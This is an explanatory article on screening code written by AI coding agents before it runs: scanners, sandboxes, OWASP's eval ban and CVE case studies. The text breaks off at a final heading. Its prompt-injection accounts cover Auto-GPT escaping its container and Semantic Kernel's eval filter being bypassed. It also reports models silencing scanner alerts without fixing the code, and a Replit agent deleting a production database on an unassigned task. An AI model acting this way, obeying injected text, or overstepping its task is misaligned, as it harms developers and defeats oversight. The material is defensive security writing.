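# Checking code written by AI agents before it runs: static analysis, dynamic analysis and bans on functions such as eval

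## What is checked before an agent's code runs, and who asks for it?

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as writing and running code, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. In conventional software development, a colleague reads a change, a test suite exercises it, and someone approves the release before the code is used. An agent can write a script and run it within seconds, often without anyone reading it first. Developers partly make up for this missing review with automated checks. Some tools examine the code without running it, others run it in isolation and record what it does, and some rules forbid particular constructs. One such rule bans eval, a function in Python, JavaScript and other languages that runs text as code. Bans on eval usually also cover similar functions, such as Python's exec.

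The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a security non-profit, reports in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that tools such as Claude Code, Cursor, Devin and Codex run shell commands, install packages, edit files, run tests and push changes to shared repositories. It adds that many developers turn on an auto-accept setting, so the agent acts with the developer's full permissions and hardly anyone confirms the individual steps. *Vibe Coding vs. Agentic Coding* (2025) contrasts this with prompt-and-response coding, in which a person stays involved at every turn.

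### Basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Examining code without running it | A scanner reads a script and reports a call to eval on line 12 |
| Dynamic analysis | Running code under observation, usually in isolation | A monitor records that a script tried to open a network connection |
| Sandbox | An isolated environment that limits what running code can reach | A container with no network access and one writable folder |
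| Finding | One report by an analyzer that a piece of code may be unsafe | "Possible SQL injection, line 40" |
| Gate | The point at which a person or program lets code through, stops it or sends it back for change | A server rejects a change that has a serious finding |
| Precision | The share of flagged programs that are insecure | 15 of 25 flagged programs are insecure: 60% |
| Recall | The share of insecure programs that the analyzer flags | The analyzer flags 15 of 20 insecure programs: 75% |

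The two percentages in the table could come from one test on 100 programs, 20 of them insecure. Flagging all 100 would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 20%, and the scanner would be useless as a gate because no code would pass.

Dynamic analysis involves running the code, so advice to do it "before execution" means running the code first somewhere harmless, such as a throwaway container with copies of the files, and only afterward where its effects matter. Such a trial relies on the isolation holding and on the code behaving as it would later.

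### Three routes to execution

Code gets from request to execution fastest when an interpreter runs it at once. A user asks a chatbot for a calculation, the model writes a short Python script because language models are unreliable at arithmetic, and the system runs the script and puts the output into the answer. The security company Trend Micro describes this pattern in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, with ChatGPT as its example, and notes that agents use sandboxes to isolate the script. Any check has to be quick because the user is waiting for a reply. In KodeAgent, a framework for building agents, a pattern detector examines the generated code and a language model then reviews it before it runs. If the pattern check fails, the framework raises an error and the script never starts. KodeAgent's developers warn that these features are by no means "bulletproof". False alarms are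 also a problem, because each one blocks a harmless request and there may be no one at hand who can judge the finding.

Agents also issue shell commands, the typed instructions that install a package, move files or start a program. These commonly run on the developer's own machine, where they can reach passwords and cloud credentials. Traditionally, a confirmation prompt lets a person take as long as they like to review a line or two of text before the command runs. Auto-accept removes the prompt, leaving only automated checks between the model's output and the shell, such as comparing the command with an allow-list (a list of what is permitted, with everything else forbidden).

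Code that an agent writes for a software product goes through more steps before it runs. The agent typically submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that others can examine before it joins the project. Automated servers build and test the change, scanners check it, and a reviewer may spend an hour on it. OWASP wants every AI-generated change to have a human owner and explicit approval before anyone merges it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has its agent run a security review before opening a pull request. The review looks for places where an attacker could supply input, scans for suspicious links and then verifies its findings. The company now also runs such reviews while Claude is generating the code.

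Product code has usually run before its release, so there is less time to check it than the release schedule suggests. An agent usually tests its work in its own shell minutes after writing it. Some files also run automatically during installation or builds, often with elevated privileges, and OWASP tells developers to treat changes to them as security-critical. A check at the pull request protects the product's future users but not the developer's machine, where the code may already have run.

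### Accidental flaws and steered agents

Generated code can be insecure even when nobody intends harm. According to a Lawfare article on AI-assisted coding, models may pick up common insecure practices and outdated libraries from the public repositories they learn from. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns that generated configurations can grant far too many permissions, leave storage unencrypted or embed sensitive values in the code.

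Zhao and colleagues (2025) used their SusVibes benchmark to measure how often agents write code that works but is insecure. The agent that did best on function produced working solutions to 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were secure, so about four in five of the working ones were not. Across twelve agent settings, an average of less than 10% of solutions were secure. Hints about the kinds of weakness to avoid raised the share of secure solutions by only about 3 percentage points and lowered the share of working ones by up to 7. The agents date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models. The more durable result is that a program can do everything its user asked for and still be open to attack.

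Accidents can also do damage immediately. In the slides *Agentic Security* (2026), John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, describes how an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a command that deleted a production database, as part of a maintenance task no one had given it.

The other danger is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. Sotiropoulos describes a case in which Auto-GPT, an early agent, was browsing a web page as a routine task. An attacker controlled the page, and text on it led the agent to download and run a script. Because its container was misconfigured, the script escaped and ran on the host computer. OWASP warns that coding agents may encounter such text in issue reports, review comments, documentation, error messages, dependency changelogs and fetched web pages. It also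 names the rules files that some tools load in every session, where a planted instruction persists. According to AWS, prompt injection works because a language model cannot reliably separate instructions from data within one context window, the stretch of text it processes at a time. AWS therefore recommends giving the agent exposed to outside content only read access and having a different agent take the trusted actions.

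A check for accidental flaws may miss a steered agent's code because malicious code need not contain a flaw. If a web application builds a database query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a scanner can recognize the pattern, which is wrong whoever wrote it. But a script that reads a folder and sends the contents to a web address could be either a backup tool or theft, depending on who asked for it and who owns the address, and neither fact is in the code. A trial run would record the outgoing connection, but it would expose the faulty query only if someone fed the application hostile input during the trial.

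Attackers also adapt to checks. Writing about a library that runs generated code, NVIDIA observed that attackers can keep crafting inputs until one evades the filter, and concluded that the only reliable boundary is a sandbox around the execution. This is a strong argument for containing injected code, but it has little bearing on a vulnerability in product code, which leaves the sandbox when the developer ships the product. A scanner's recall on accidental flaws also can't be assumed to hold against attackers, because they can try again.

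The two dangers overlap in one case, when an injected instruction tells an agent to weaken a security control. The result looks like an ordinary mistake, and a vulnerability scanner has some chance of catching it, whatever its origin.

### OWASP's guidelines on unexpected code execution

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications contains the clearest published demand for both scans and a ban on eval. OWASP (2025) released the list in December 2025 after more than a year of work, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and technology providers. Its expert review board includes people from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. OWASP has no regulatory power, so the list binds only those who adopt it. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, includes it among the references for its AI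 Governance Framework. The list's authority comes from agreement among informed experts, and OWASP's announcement cites no experiment on how well the recommended measures work.

The fifth entry, ASI05, has the title "Unexpected Code Execution". In Sotiropoulos's summary it covers unsafe code generation, shell execution and deserialization (turning stored data back into live program objects) that crafted prompts or poisoned inputs set off. The boundaries with other entries are loose. Sotiropoulos files the Replit deletion under "Rogue Agents", while the security vendor PointGuard AI, in *OWASP ASI05*, counts it as a case of unexpected code execution. The developer Will Velida reproduces the entry's seven guidelines in *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents*. In condensed form they are:

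| | What OWASP asks developers to do | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Validate inputs and encode outputs, to sanitize generated code | Before the run |
| 2 | Keep agents from acting directly on production systems; require security evaluations and tests with hostile input first | Before release |
| 3 | "Ban eval in production agents"; require safe interpreters and taint tracking on generated code | Before and during the run |
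| 4 | Never run as root, the all-powerful administrator account; use sandboxed containers with strict limits; block packages with known vulnerabilities; restrict file access | Mostly during the run |
| 5 | Isolate each session, grant the fewest privileges, fail safely, and put validation gates between generation and execution | Before and during the run |
| 6 | Require human approval for runs with elevated privileges; keep an allow-list for automatic execution under version control | Before the run |
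| 7 | "Do static scans before execution"; monitor at runtime, watch for signs of prompt injection, and log all generation and runs | Before, during and after the run |

A safe interpreter runs generated code but lets it use only a chosen part of the language. Taint tracking follows data from an untrusted source to a place where it could do harm. The guidelines mention static scanning by name but not a trial run of each script. The closest equivalents to a trial run are the security evaluations and hostile tests in the second guideline.

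The wording on eval does not specify whose code the ban covers. It may cover only the agent's own program, which should then never pass a model's output to eval. It may also cover the code that the agent writes, in which case a scanner has to search every generated script for the call. The mention of taint tracking "on generated code" favors the wider reading. Velida applies the narrower one to Biotrackr, a chatbot for personal health data. Its model can only choose among twelve tools, all C# methods that Velida compiled in advance, and fill in their parameters. Biotrackr meets the ban easily because it generates no code. An agent built to run generated scripts cannot comply this way, because its interpreter does what eval does. For such an agent, the guideline amounts in practice to a requirement for a safe interpreter.

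OWASP's instruction to scan is just as imprecise. It doesn't specify a type of scanner or how severe a finding must be to stop a run, so two teams could both follow it and check quite different things. Velida's pipeline checks the container's configuration, looks for packages with known vulnerabilities and requires tests to cover 70% of the code. These are sensible checks on the chatbot before deployment, but none of them would inspect a script that an agent wrote in the middle of a conversation.

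Neither demand began with agents. An older OWASP standard for applications in general already includes the requirement *The use of eval() or other dynamic code execution features are avoided* at all three of its levels of rigor. Where there is no alternative, developers may use these features if they sanitize or sandbox any user input before it runs. The first guideline of ASI05 refers to *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in OWASP's separate list for language-model applications. That entry advises treating the model like any other user and validating what it returns.

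### The 2026 list and government guidance

OWASP revised its language-model list in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that this list now covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that act through tools. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth place to tenth, although its scope grew to include text that a terminal or code editor interprets as control sequences. Invicti's account of the entry mentions no ban on eval and no scan before execution. The lower rank is weak evidence that the risk has shrunk, because ranks are relative and OWASP gave a community vote three times the weight of its incident data.

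Excessive Agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's ranking. OWASP's newer work also tends to favor limits on what a running agent can do. In September OWASP (2026) announced that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, which concerns enforcement at runtime.

Governments have so far emphasized containment. On May 1, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the 30-page document as the first from these countries to deal specifically with agentic AI. Its leading directive, quoted by TinyFish, is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for it, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk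 containment over efficiency gains". This directive supports sandboxes and backups more directly than it supports any particular scan, and it does not prescribe a method for checking code.

NIST is still developing its contribution, a set of overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. The project is now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. NIST's website also hosts Sotiropoulos's slides, and a NIST researcher sits on OWASP's review board, but neither makes the seven guidelines NIST policy.

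## How does a static scanner examine generated code?

A static scanner first turns the text of a program into a structure it can search. Simple scanners compare that structure with a list of known bad patterns. More thorough ones also trace where each piece of data can go in the program, which takes longer but finds flaws that can't be seen in any single line.

Suppose a company asks an agent to let staff download reports by name from an internal website. The agent writes this Python code, using Flask, a common library for web applications:

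```python
 1  import os
 2  import subprocess
 3  from flask import Flask, request
 4
 5  app = Flask(__name__)
 6  REPORTS = "/srv/reports"
 7
 8  def read_file(path):
 9      with open(path, "rb") as f:
10          return f.read()
11
12  @app.route("/export")
13  def export_report():
14      name = request.args.get("name")
15      subprocess.run(f"logger exported {name}", shell=True)
16      path = os.path.join(REPORTS, name)
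17      return read_file(path)
```

When someone opens the export page, line 14 takes the report's name from the web request and line 15 records the export in the system log. Lines 16 and 17 then find the file and send it back. The code works, but it builds a shell command from text the visitor supplies, lets the visitor choose the file path, and never checks whether the visitor is allowed to read the report.

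### From text to a syntax tree

A parser converts the program into a syntax tree, in which each node stands for one element, such as an assignment, a function call or a piece of text. Line 15 becomes a call node, with the function name subprocess.run, the text of the command and the setting shell=True beneath it. A tree is easier to search reliably than raw text. A text search for "eval(" also matches a comment that warns against eval, or a call to a harmless function named retrieval. The tree leaves out comments and stores the function's full name in its own node, so a search for calls to eval avoids both false matches.

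Parsing a short script takes milliseconds and is a check in itself. The agent framework KodeAgent first passes generated code to Python's own parser and returns an error if the parser rejects it. Other systems need to handle unparseable code deliberately. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to pass findings back to a model, discarded programs that did not parse, because an analyzer reports nothing on them. A gate that treated "no findings" as "safe" would let such files through. Most of them would fail to run in Python anyway. The risk comes from files that the interpreter accepts but the scanner can't parse, for instance because they use newer syntax.

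CodeShield, Meta's scanner for generated code, can check broken code, partly because it uses rules that match plain text. The insecure sample in Meta's *CodeShield Scanner Tutorial* has a stray closing parenthesis that would make Python reject it, but the output shown still lists three findings. All three concern the same call to MD5, an outdated hashing function, so the number of findings is a poor measure of how many flaws a program has.

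### Matching rules against the tree

Bandit, a free scanner for Python, builds a syntax tree for each file and runs a set of plugins on the nodes. OpenStack's *B602* documents the plugin that matters here. It looks for calls that start another program with shell=True, and rates them as high severity if the code assembles the command from pieces of text. A fixed command without special characters gets a low rating. In condensed form, the finding for the export function is:

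```text
B602   process started through a shell   severity: high   line 15
```

The danger is that a shell gives some characters a special meaning, so whoever controls the report's name can influence which commands run. The fix is to start the logging program directly and pass the message to it as a single argument, with no shell to interpret it:

```python
15      subprocess.run(["logger", f"exported {name}"])
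```

B602 no longer applies. Bandit's rule for programs started without a shell, B603, produces low-severity findings, so a gate limited to medium severity and above, the setting Lunghi and colleagues used, would not act on them.

Semgrep works on the same principle in many languages. Its rules resemble the code they are meant to find, with placeholders for the parts that vary, so a developer can write a new rule without programming a plugin. Lunghi and colleagues used a frozen copy of Semgrep's 225 security audit rules.

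Bandit flagged line 15 because of how the code builds the command, without establishing that the name came from a visitor. It would have raised the same alarm if the name came from a fixed list inside the program, which is one reason pattern scanners produce many false alarms. The scanner misses the file path flaw on line 9 because it has no rule against every call to open with a variable path. Almost any Python program reads files with open, so such a rule would flag most programs.

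### Following data from source to sink

Whether line 9 is safe depends on where the path came from. In security analysis, a source is a place where untrusted data enters the program, and a sink is a place where that data could do harm. Semgrep's taint rules report a finding when data from a source reaches a sink without passing through a sanitizer, which is code that cleans or checks the data. Here the source is the web request on line 14 and the sink is the call to open.

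CodeQL, the analyzer of the code-hosting platform GitHub, specializes in this kind of search. It stores the code in a database and runs queries on it. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* explains that CodeQL builds a graph of how values move when the program runs, in addition to the syntax tree. An expression that produces a value has a node in this graph, while an if statement has none because it carries no value. Ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value as long as it stays the same. Taint tracking also follows values derived from it. If x is untrusted and the program computes y = x + 1, then y is tainted too. Checking the export function requires taint tracking because line 16 combines the visitor's text and the folder's name into a new string.

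The analysis also has to cross from one function to another. The source is in export_report and the sink is in read_file, so an analysis confined to single functions would miss the connection. Semgrep distinguishes between analysis per function, per file and across files, and its free edition stops at the boundary of each function. CodeQL can do the wider analysis, called global data flow. It has a ready-made query for this flaw, described in GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, with a security severity of 7.5 out of 10. Condensed, the finding is:

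```text
py/path-injection   security severity: 7.5
source   line 14   request.args.get("name")
step     line 16   os.path.join(REPORTS, name)
step     line 17   path handed to read_file
sink     line 9    open(path, "rb")
```

Joining the name to the reports folder does not confine it there. A name can contain steps up to a parent folder, and if it is a complete path, Python's join function drops the reports folder altogether. GitHub's remedy is to simplify the path first and then check that it still begins with the permitted folder:

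```python
16      path = os.path.normpath(os.path.join(REPORTS, name))
17      if not path.startswith(REPORTS + os.sep):
18          return "Not found", 404
19      return read_file(path)
```

The separator added on line 17 keeps the check from accepting a neighboring folder whose name begins with the same characters. GitHub's own example of good code compares only the folder's name, so a developer could copy it and clear the finding, but the check would still accept such a folder.

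The graph for global data flow can be very large and slow to compute. CodeQL cannot trace data through library functions whose source code is unavailable unless someone describes how those functions behave. Some behavior also can't be known until the program runs. The results depend on the lists of sources and sinks, too. If the company reads reports through a storage library whose functions aren't on the list of sinks, CodeQL won't flag the flow.

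A scan takes roughly 30 to 120 seconds with Semgrep and 5 to 30 minutes with CodeQL, according to one open-source tool's documentation on Mintlify. These times depend heavily on the size of the project, but they explain why few systems run CodeQL on a script while a user waits for an answer.

### The check that is missing

After both fixes, anyone who can open the export page can still download any report in the folder, including, say, the one on salaries. The repair takes two lines, plus a function that the company has to write:

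```python
if not may_read(current_user, name):
    return "Forbidden", 403
```

Neither Bandit nor CodeQL reports that these lines are missing. The code contains no forbidden call, and no data reaches a place it shouldn't, because the function is meant to send a report to the person who asked for it. Lunghi and colleagues list missing authorization checks among the flaws that pattern rules cannot detect. The company's policy specifies who may read which report, and the same code would be fine for a folder of public brochures.

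A team can narrow the gap by adding its own rule, for instance that every function serving a web page must call may_read. A scanner can easily enforce this rule, but it would confirm only that the call is present, not that may_read gives the right answer, which no automated check can determine for every program.

### Where the gate can sit

The position of the gate determines how much code the scanner can examine and how long it may take. For the export function, the main options compare as follows:

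| Position of the gate | Code available to the scanner | Flaws it could realistically catch | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each generated line | An unfinished file | Shell command | Return the finding to the model |
| Before each action | One script, command or edit | Shell command | Block, warn or ask a person |
| Before a commit or pull request | The whole change and the project around it | Shell command and file path | Have the agent fix it, then ask for review |
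| In the project's test pipeline | The same, with more time | Shell command and file path | Fail the build or warn |

Lunghi and colleagues built the earliest kind. Their program runs Semgrep whenever the model completes a line and the code so far can be parsed. If Semgrep reports a finding, the program stops the model, deletes the flagged line and everything after it, and adds the finding and a recommendation to the prompt. The model then continues from that point. If the same finding returns, the program goes back to the beginning, because an early decision, such as the choice of a library, may be the cause. In the example, the program would stop the model as soon as it finished line 15.

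This method and a variant that puts the finding in a code comment used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many output tokens (units of text the model produces) as unguided generation. Methods that repeatedly revise a finished program used up to 24.1 times as many. The early check can still let flagged code through. In the experiment, the analyzer was switched off after five rollbacks and the model was allowed to finish, even with the finding unresolved. Anyone using the technique in a product would need another check afterward.

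### Checks before an action

A check before each action has to be fast, but it can stop code that is about to run. KodeAgent combines a pattern detector, a language-model review, a sandbox and an allow-list of modules that a script may import. According to KodeAgent, critical patterns such as a call to eval stop the script at once. Less serious patterns add points to a score, and a score above 15 also stops the script. A high-risk pattern adds at most 7 points, so a script can contain two of them and still pass the pattern detector.

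KodeAgent's default allow-list has seven modules, for tasks such as handling text and data structures. It would reject the export function at line 1, because that line imports Python's module for working with the operating system. The restriction suits a script that adds up sales figures, but it would prevent an agent from writing a web application. KodeAgent reports that its security checks add about 100 to 200 milliseconds. That is plausible for searching a syntax tree, but a review by a language model will often take longer.

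A scanner can block some risky functions and require a person's authorization for others, as the source file *R/utils_ast.R* in the R package aisdk does. A script that calls eval or opens a network socket stops with an error. If a script deletes a file or downloads something, the package prompts a person for authorization, and stops the script if there is no way to prompt anyone. This keeps useful but risky operations available, though it means interrupting someone.

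CodeShield scans code more generally and still adds only a short delay. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents it as one of three guardrails in a framework for agents, and reports that Meta uses the framework in production. Of the other two, one looks for prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards, and the other looks for signs in the agent's reasoning that it has departed from the user's goal. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how to connect the framework to OpenAI's Codex through hooks, which run an outside program before or after an agent's action.

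CodeShield scans code in two stages. The first uses lightweight pattern matching and, according to Meta's *CodeShield*, takes under 100 milliseconds. About 90% of inputs need only this stage. Suspicious code goes on to a fuller analysis, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. Code that looks harmless in the first stage skips the second, so a flaw that only the fuller analysis could recognize gets through unless something else in the code looks suspicious. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, when CodeShield blocks code, the agent has to repair it before it reaches the user.

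Meta's benchmark paper *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% for CodeShield's rule library, meaning that about one alarm in 25 was false and the rules missed about one insecure program in five. The figures come from an earlier test, in which Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (*Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, 2023) labeled 50 model outputs per programming language by hand and compared their labels with the library's findings.

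The recall figure is probably too high. Bhatt and colleagues derived their test prompts from open-source code in which the same library had already flagged an insecure practice, so the models' answers tended to involve weaknesses that the rules cover. The library's roughly 189 rules address 50 kinds of weakness, and the test provides little evidence about any others.

Precision depends on how common insecure code is. In the 2023 test, models produced insecure code about 30% of the time. At that rate, the reported figures imply false alarms on roughly 1.4% of secure programs. If only 5% of programs were insecure and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 75%, so one alarm in four would be false. A team should therefore measure precision on its own agent's output before letting CodeShield block code automatically.

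### Scans of a complete change

Checks that run later can use slower tools. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* recommends further static and dynamic analysis in the pipeline that builds and ships the software, because CodeShield may miss vulnerabilities. GitHub runs such checks slightly earlier, before its Copilot agent opens a pull request for review. It introduced them in 2025 (*Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*) and extended them in 2026 to other agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*).

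GitHub runs CodeQL on the agent's code, looks for passwords and access keys left in it, and checks newly added packages. A language model also reviews the change. If these checks find a problem, Copilot tries to fix it before finishing the pull request. GitHub does not guarantee that the fix will succeed, so a person must review and merge the change, and the agent cannot approve its own work. The checks are on by default, but according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), a project's administrators can turn them off individually, for example because CodeQL is slow. On a large project, a team therefore has the most reason to disable CodeQL, even though it is the check most likely to catch the file path.

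Copilot may also run the project's tests before the scan is complete. GitHub limits the possible damage by restricting the agent's internet access. By default, GitHub also waits for a person to approve before it starts the project's automated workflows on the agent's code.

Returning a finding to an agent works best if something other than the agent verifies the repair. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes an agent that takes a CodeQL finding, proposes a fix and reruns CodeQL to see whether the finding has gone, typically within 2 to 4 minutes. The rerun is useful evidence, but it shows only that the query no longer matches. Lunghi and colleagues had to include a category for findings the model had "silenced", meaning that the alarm stopped but the program was still insecure.

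### Packages that do not exist

A scan of the agent's own code doesn't cover the packages that the code imports. Suppose the company now wants its reports as PDF files, and the agent imports a conversion package with a plausible name that the model made up. The parser accepts the import line because it is valid Python, and no ordinary code rule matches it. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails. But OWASP warns that attackers watch for names that models invent and publish malicious packages under them. The installation then succeeds and puts the attacker's code on the machine, even though no one injected a prompt or touched the project.

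OWASP tells developers to confirm that a suggested package exists, but that check stops helping once an attacker has registered the name. OWASP's other warning signs are more useful then, and they include a package being less than 30 days old, having very few downloads, or coming from a single maintainer with no other packages. A program can enforce a minimum age before every installation, but an attacker can wait out the limit. An internal allow-list of approved packages gives stronger protection, though someone has to maintain it and the agent can't use any other package.

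These checks need to happen before the agent installs anything, because a package can run code during installation. GitHub compares new packages with its database of known malware and of vulnerabilities rated high or critical, and flags problems before the pull request opens. By then the agent may already have installed the package to test its work. The database also can't include malicious packages that no one has reported yet.

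Genuine packages also need checking, because the versions that models suggest are often out of date and have known vulnerabilities. Auditing tools such as pip-audit for Python and npm audit for JavaScript compare a project's packages with public vulnerability records. OWASP recommends running them on every list of packages that an agent produces, and having the pipeline reject a change if they find a vulnerability.

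## Why is eval banned, and what can replace it?

A static scanner can examine only code that already exists, but eval lets a program create more code later. In Python, eval("2 + 3") returns 5. If the string instead contains a call to a function that deletes files, eval runs that too.

### How eval works

Python handles a call to eval in three steps. It parses the text into a syntax tree, compiles the tree into instructions for the interpreter, and runs these inside the program that made the call. The new code therefore has all of that program's permissions. Unless the developer restricts it, it can also use the program's variables:

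```python
discount = 0.2
price = eval("100 * (1 - discount)")   # 80.0
```

In JavaScript, code run by eval can change the local variables of the function that called eval, as Richards, Hammer and colleagues explain in *The Eval that Men Do*, a 2011 study of popular websites.

Python's eval accepts only a single expression, meaning code that produces a value, while exec accepts whole programs with imports and function definitions. This limit on eval offers little protection, because a function call is also an expression. Several other features turn text or stored data into running code:

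| Feature | What it runs | Usual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| exec in Python | A whole program held as text | An ordinary function |
| Function constructor in JavaScript | Text that becomes the body of a new function | An ordinary function |
| setTimeout in JavaScript, when given text | The text, after a delay | The same timer, given a function |
| A shell started with a command as text | Everything the shell recognizes as a command | A program name and a list of arguments |
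| Template engines | Expressions inside a template | A fixed template that receives outside text only as values |
| pickle in Python | Function calls recorded in a stored file | A plain data format such as JSON |

A template engine fills in placeholders, such as the customer's name in an email, and many engines also evaluate expressions there. This is reasonable when the developer writes the template and outsiders supply only the values. But if an agent builds the template itself from outside text, the engine may run expressions that an attacker wrote. PointGuard AI lists template engines and memory tools that accept an attacker's input among its patterns of unexpected code execution.

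Pickle is a Python format for saving program objects to a file. To rebuild an object, Python follows instructions in the file, which can include function calls. Loading a stranger's file can therefore run the stranger's code, even if the loading script contains nothing resembling eval. *Python Security*, a collection of security notes for the language, advises against ever using pickle with untrusted data.

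### The case for a ban

The older argument against eval is that it turns data into code. A program normally keeps the two separate, so a report's name remains text whatever characters it contains. If the program passes that name to eval, whoever chose the name can decide what the program does. Fedora's *The Python Programming Language*, a security guide for developers, recommends avoiding eval, exec and compile altogether, and reading numbers with int and float, which only convert text to a number.

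An agent adds a step to this path. A web page that the model reads can influence the model's answer, so if the application passes that answer to eval, an attacker can reach eval without contacting the application. A developer who would never pass a visitor's message to eval might still pass it a model's answer, because the answer seems to come from inside the application.

Python's documentation gained an explicit warning about eval only recently. DanielRuf (2024) requested one after reading a blog post about code injection caused by generative AI. Ruf, Podoprigora and Zijlstra then added a notice that eval "executes arbitrary code" and that calling it with user input may create vulnerabilities.

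The other argument concerns the scan. Suppose an agent writes these two lines for a payroll program:

```python
formula = fetch_formula("bonus")
bonus = eval(formula)
```

A scanner can find the call to eval, but the formula that eval will run doesn't exist yet. Taint tracking may show that the formula will come from an untrusted source, but not what it will do. According to Richards and colleagues, an analysis that must never miss a possible behavior has to make pessimistic assumptions about such code, and much research on JavaScript ignored or forbade eval. Similarly, a gate can either let unknown code through or reject the call and require code that a scanner can read.

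This second argument works only if the script can't get new code some other way. A script without eval can still download a program and start it, or import a package that no one has checked. The ban therefore needs to be combined with restrictions on packages and shell commands. The ban also matters little when the text passed to eval is a constant, as in eval("2 + 3"), because a scanner could parse that text. Such a call is also unnecessary, since the developer could write the sum directly.

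### Two bans with the same name

The two arguments support different rules. The danger of turning data into code is mainly a reason to keep eval out of the agent's own software, wherever a model's output could reach it. The difficulty of scanning is a reason to keep it out of the code that the agent writes. OWASP's guideline doesn't specify which it means, and a team has to enforce them separately:

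| | Ban in the agent's own software | Ban in generated code |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The software never passes model output to eval | No generated script contains a call to eval |
| Main benefit | Model output can't run with the agent's permissions | The scanner sees more of what will run |
| Time of the check | Before the team releases the agent | Before each script runs |
| What it leaves open | Other tools that can do damage | Harmful code that doesn't need eval |

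An agent can follow a ban on eval in generated scripts while breaking a ban on using eval or exec to run them, or the reverse. For example, it could reject every generated script that mentions eval, then run the rest by calling exec in its own process, where they can access its passwords. A script that reads those passwords and sends them elsewhere would pass the check because it doesn't need eval.

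An agent built to run generated code already evaluates text, because its interpreter does the same job as eval. Banning eval therefore can't make such an agent as safe as one that runs no generated code.

The ban can move all execution of generated code to one controlled place. If a calculator tool, a search filter and a report template each call eval, each can run code inside the agent's main process, probably without a scan or a time limit, and the developers would have to protect all three. If they remove those calls and send every script to a single sandbox, they can put the scan, the log and the limits there, and keep passwords out of the sandbox.

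This reply is a much better reason to ban eval in the agent's own software than in the code it generates. Inside a sandbox that contains nothing valuable and can't reach the network, a script with eval can do little more than a script without it, so banning eval in generated code mostly makes the code easier to scan. That ban matters more when the code will be used outside the sandbox, for example as part of a product.

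### When model output reached eval or exec

The best-known early case involved LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. Its LLMMathChain component answered mathematical questions by having the model write an expression and then evaluating it. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-29374*, the component evaluated the expression with Python's exec, so an attacker who could influence the model's output could run any Python code. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), dates from April 2023 and covers versions up to 0.0.131. The flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

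LLMMathChain only had to do arithmetic, but it ran the model's output with exec, which can run any Python code. The developers had to replace exec, because scanning the output for the word eval would not have stopped harmful code that doesn't use that function.

Three years later, the same kind of mistake appeared in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for agents. *When Prompts Become Shells* (Microsoft, 2026) describes two vulnerabilities that the company's researchers found in the framework. Only one of them, CVE-2026-26030, involved eval.

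The researchers demonstrated the attack with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with the city as a parameter. The framework inserted the city's name into the text of a small Python function that compared it with each hotel's city, then used eval to turn the text into a working function. An attacker who controlled the city parameter could therefore add code to the function. One prompt was enough to start a program on the computer running the agent. The attacker needed a way to influence the agent's input, and the search tool had to use the framework's in-memory store with default settings.

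The framework's developers had anticipated the risk and checked the text against a list of forbidden names, but the researchers found a way around the list. The fix, in version 1.39.4 of the Python package, accepts only permitted kinds of syntax and function calls, blocks dangerous attributes, and lets the filter refer only to the record it is checking. As a workaround, GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-xjw9-4gw8-4rqx* (2026) recommends not using the in-memory store in production systems.

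The default filter didn't need eval at all. An ordinary function could have made the same comparison:

```python
def matches(record, field, value):
    return getattr(record, field) == value
```

The developer chooses the field, here the city, and the model supplies only the value. Python compares that value with the stored one and never parses it as code, so the value can safely contain any characters. This would have removed the danger for a simple search, but it would not be enough for a developer who wants to write complicated filters as text.

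Microsoft concludes more broadly that developers should treat every tool parameter a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. Velida follows this principle in the health chatbot Biotrackr, whose tools accept only dates that parse correctly. They also reject ranges longer than 365 days, because even a valid date range could request far too much data.

A ban on eval would not have prevented the other vulnerability, CVE-2026-25592, because generated code could leave its sandbox through a file transfer. Semantic Kernel already ran generated Python code in a separate cloud sandbox, and a helper function on the host computer copied files out of it. The .NET version of the framework accidentally offered this function to the model as a tool. Because the function did not check the destination, an injected prompt could make the model use it to save a harmful script in a folder whose contents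 Windows runs at the next sign-in. The developers removed the function from the model's tools and added a check on file paths for programs that call it directly.

### What happened when the web tried to give up eval

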